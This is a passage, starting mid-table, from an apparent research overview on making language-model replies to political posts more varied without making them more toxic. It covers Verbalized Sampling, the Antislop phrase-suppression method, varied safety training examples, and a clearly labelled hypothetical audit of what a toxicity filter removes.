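| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.2 | 24.6 | 27.6 | 50.1 | 44.8 | 43.4 |
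| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 62.2 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 29.6 | 34.6 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.9 |

Diversity rose in all four models. Quality fell by three to seven points in three of them and stayed level in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking GPT-4.1 for more sets of five in the same conversation raised diversity to 30.8 and almost eliminated the loss of quality, with a quality score of 58.9.

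The plain list accounts for much of the gain, from about a third for Claude to nearly nine-tenths for GPT-4.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for all the answers in a plain list did about as well as also asking for probabilities, or better. GPT-4o's coverage on a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each was 92.8% with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A developer should try a plain list first, since it is simpler and may work just as well.

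A different prompt may recover some of the variety that post-training appears to remove. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model continue poems. When the models were asked for one continuation at a time, diversity was 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With the Verbalized Sampling prompt, it stayed at around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's 45.4%.

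The test of Verbalized Sampling closest to political argument used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and various models played the person being persuaded. Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated donations with real ones using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. The statistic averaged 0.390 with ordinary prompting, 0.287 with a plain list and 0.198 with one version of Verbalized Sampling. Distinct-1 rose from 0.178 to 0.269, still well below the 0.419 for people. They also report more realistic resistance and changes of mind, which are argument moves, but they give examples of these rather than counts.

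Matching the range in the pretraining data is a questionable goal for politics. When the researchers asked models to name a US state, the probability of each state was close to how often it appeared in a large collection of web pages. If the same happened with arguments, the model would reproduce how often people publish each argument online, not how many people believe it.

The safety test of Verbalized Sampling used 353 harmful requests and six models. The average refusal rate was 98.2% with ordinary prompting and 97.5% with Verbalized Sampling, a small change compared with the differences between models. However, refusal rates do not measure toxicity, and a prompt that asks for improbable replies might produce ruder ones. Checking this would require scoring the replies for toxicity.

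### Removing stock phrases

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model overuses each phrase by dividing the phrase's frequency in the model's writing by its frequency in human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text.

While the model writes, the Antislop program looks for phrases on a list. If one appears, the program returns to its first token, reduces that token's probability and chooses again:

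$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0, which allows the phrase, to 1, which blocks it. If the first word of "let's embrace" has a probability of 60%, a strength of 0.1 reduces its weight to 6%, and after rescaling the model chooses it about 13% of the time. Ordinary word bans apply as soon as the first token appears, so they also block harmless phrases that begin the same way.

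This program eliminated the listed phrases from Gemma's writing and slightly improved its quality scores, but made generation 69% to 96% slower. To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues trained the model to prefer several suitable alternatives to the first token of each phrase, while keeping its scores for other words close to their original values. Training removed 83% to 92% of the phrases, with writing quality within 1% of the original and lexical diversity at 95% to 102% of it. DPO removed 80% to 82% of the phrases and lowered the quality score by 6 to 15 points out of 100.

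A counterspeech developer could use the same method to find phrases such as "we should strive to", which Bonaldi and colleagues found more often with a safety prompt. The developer would need to use replies written by people as the comparison text, since the original baseline used fiction and general word frequencies. But removing a phrase does not add a missing reason, and the model may reword the platitude.

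Paech and colleagues tested Antislop mainly on creative writing, mathematics and general knowledge, not on toxicity or political argument. Adding slurs to its list would be simple, but Gehman and colleagues found that a blocklist barely reduced GPT-2's toxicity. Antislop is better suited to removing clichés after another method has dealt with abuse.

### Safety examples in varied styles

A developer can also vary the safety examples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on four sets of safe responses to harmful requests. From least to most varied, the sets used one fixed template, several templates, ordinary responses, and responses in different styles.

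They expected narrow data to make safety less stable. In a simplified version of their theory, the pull back towards earlier behaviour depends on the sum of squares of the model's probabilities for different safe continuations:

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

The sum is 1 if every safe response begins the same way, and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely. If two models respond safely equally often, this part of the pull would therefore be ten times as strong in the model with a single opening.

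The experiment started with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B base models that had been trained only to follow ordinary instructions. Models trained on more varied examples gave safe responses more often. The researchers then trained the models further, either on harmful responses or on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models trained on narrower examples lost their safety faster, even when they started with the same rate of safe responses as the others.

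Varied safety examples might therefore help an assistant keep its safeguards when someone later fine-tunes it on political posts. However, the cause is unproven because Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size.

The experiment measured whether responses to malicious prompts were safe, and it did not report a loss in general quality. It did not measure the toxicity of political arguments or the variety of the model's writing. A model could learn many ways to decline harmful requests and still use one template for every post about taxes. To test for a wider benefit, researchers could give the four versions the same political prompts and compare their toxicity and argument moves.

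### Checking what a toxicity filter removes

A developer can combine these ideas without retraining a model. Suppose a model has to reply to a post that calls for an end to rent control:

1. Ask for five different replies at a time, 40 times, to produce 200 candidates. Collect another 200 with ordinary prompting as a comparison, using the same length limit.
2. Have people discard incoherent replies, then label each remaining reply's position and argument moves before they see any toxicity scores.
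3. Score the replies with an open classifier whose version will not change, and set aside those above 0.5.
4. Count the moves before and after this rejection.
5. Have people read every rejected reply and a sample of the accepted ones. They can restore harmless replies and remove courteous but intolerant ones that the classifier missed.

Here is a made-up result in which all 200 candidates are coherent and each makes one main move:

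| Move | Candidates | Rejected | Left after filter | Left after human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 70 | 4 | 66 | 66 |
| Tells a personal story | 40 | 6 | 34 | 34 |
| Appeals to fairness | 40 | 2 | 38 | 38 |
| Points out an inconsistency | 30 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| Mocks the proposal | 20 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 46 | 154 | 172 |
| Effective number of moves | 4.6 | – | 3.8 | 4.4 |

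The filter rejected 23% of all replies, but 60% (18 of 30) of those that pointed out an inconsistency and 80% of those that mocked the proposal. Removing the same number of replies at random, 46, would have taken about seven of the 30 that pointed out an inconsistency, and hardly ever more than 13. The classifier was therefore responding to something associated with pointing out an inconsistency, such as the word "hypocrite".

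In this example, the readers decide that 18 of the rejected replies are sharp but not abusive. Restoring them raises the effective number of moves from 3.8 to 4.4. The developer can ask the model to rewrite the 16 abusive replies that pointed out an inconsistency or mocked the proposal, so that they make the same point without the insult. A person should check the new versions, since automatic rewriting can reverse a statement's meaning.

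The developer should also repeat the count for the positions that the replies take. A classifier that reacts to the names of minority groups might reject more replies from the side that defends those groups, even if every argument move still appears in the replies that remain.

Choosing at random among the replies that have passed the toxicity threshold and the human check preserves the mix of argumentative moves. If the developer always chose the reply with the lowest toxicity score, the method would favour the blandest reply and lose much of the variety it is meant to keep.

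The comparison set then shows whether the extra effort was worthwhile. If ordinary prompting produced an effective number of 2.5 and the filter rejected almost nothing, the more varied candidates would still cover a wider range of moves after filtering, even without restoring any rejected replies.
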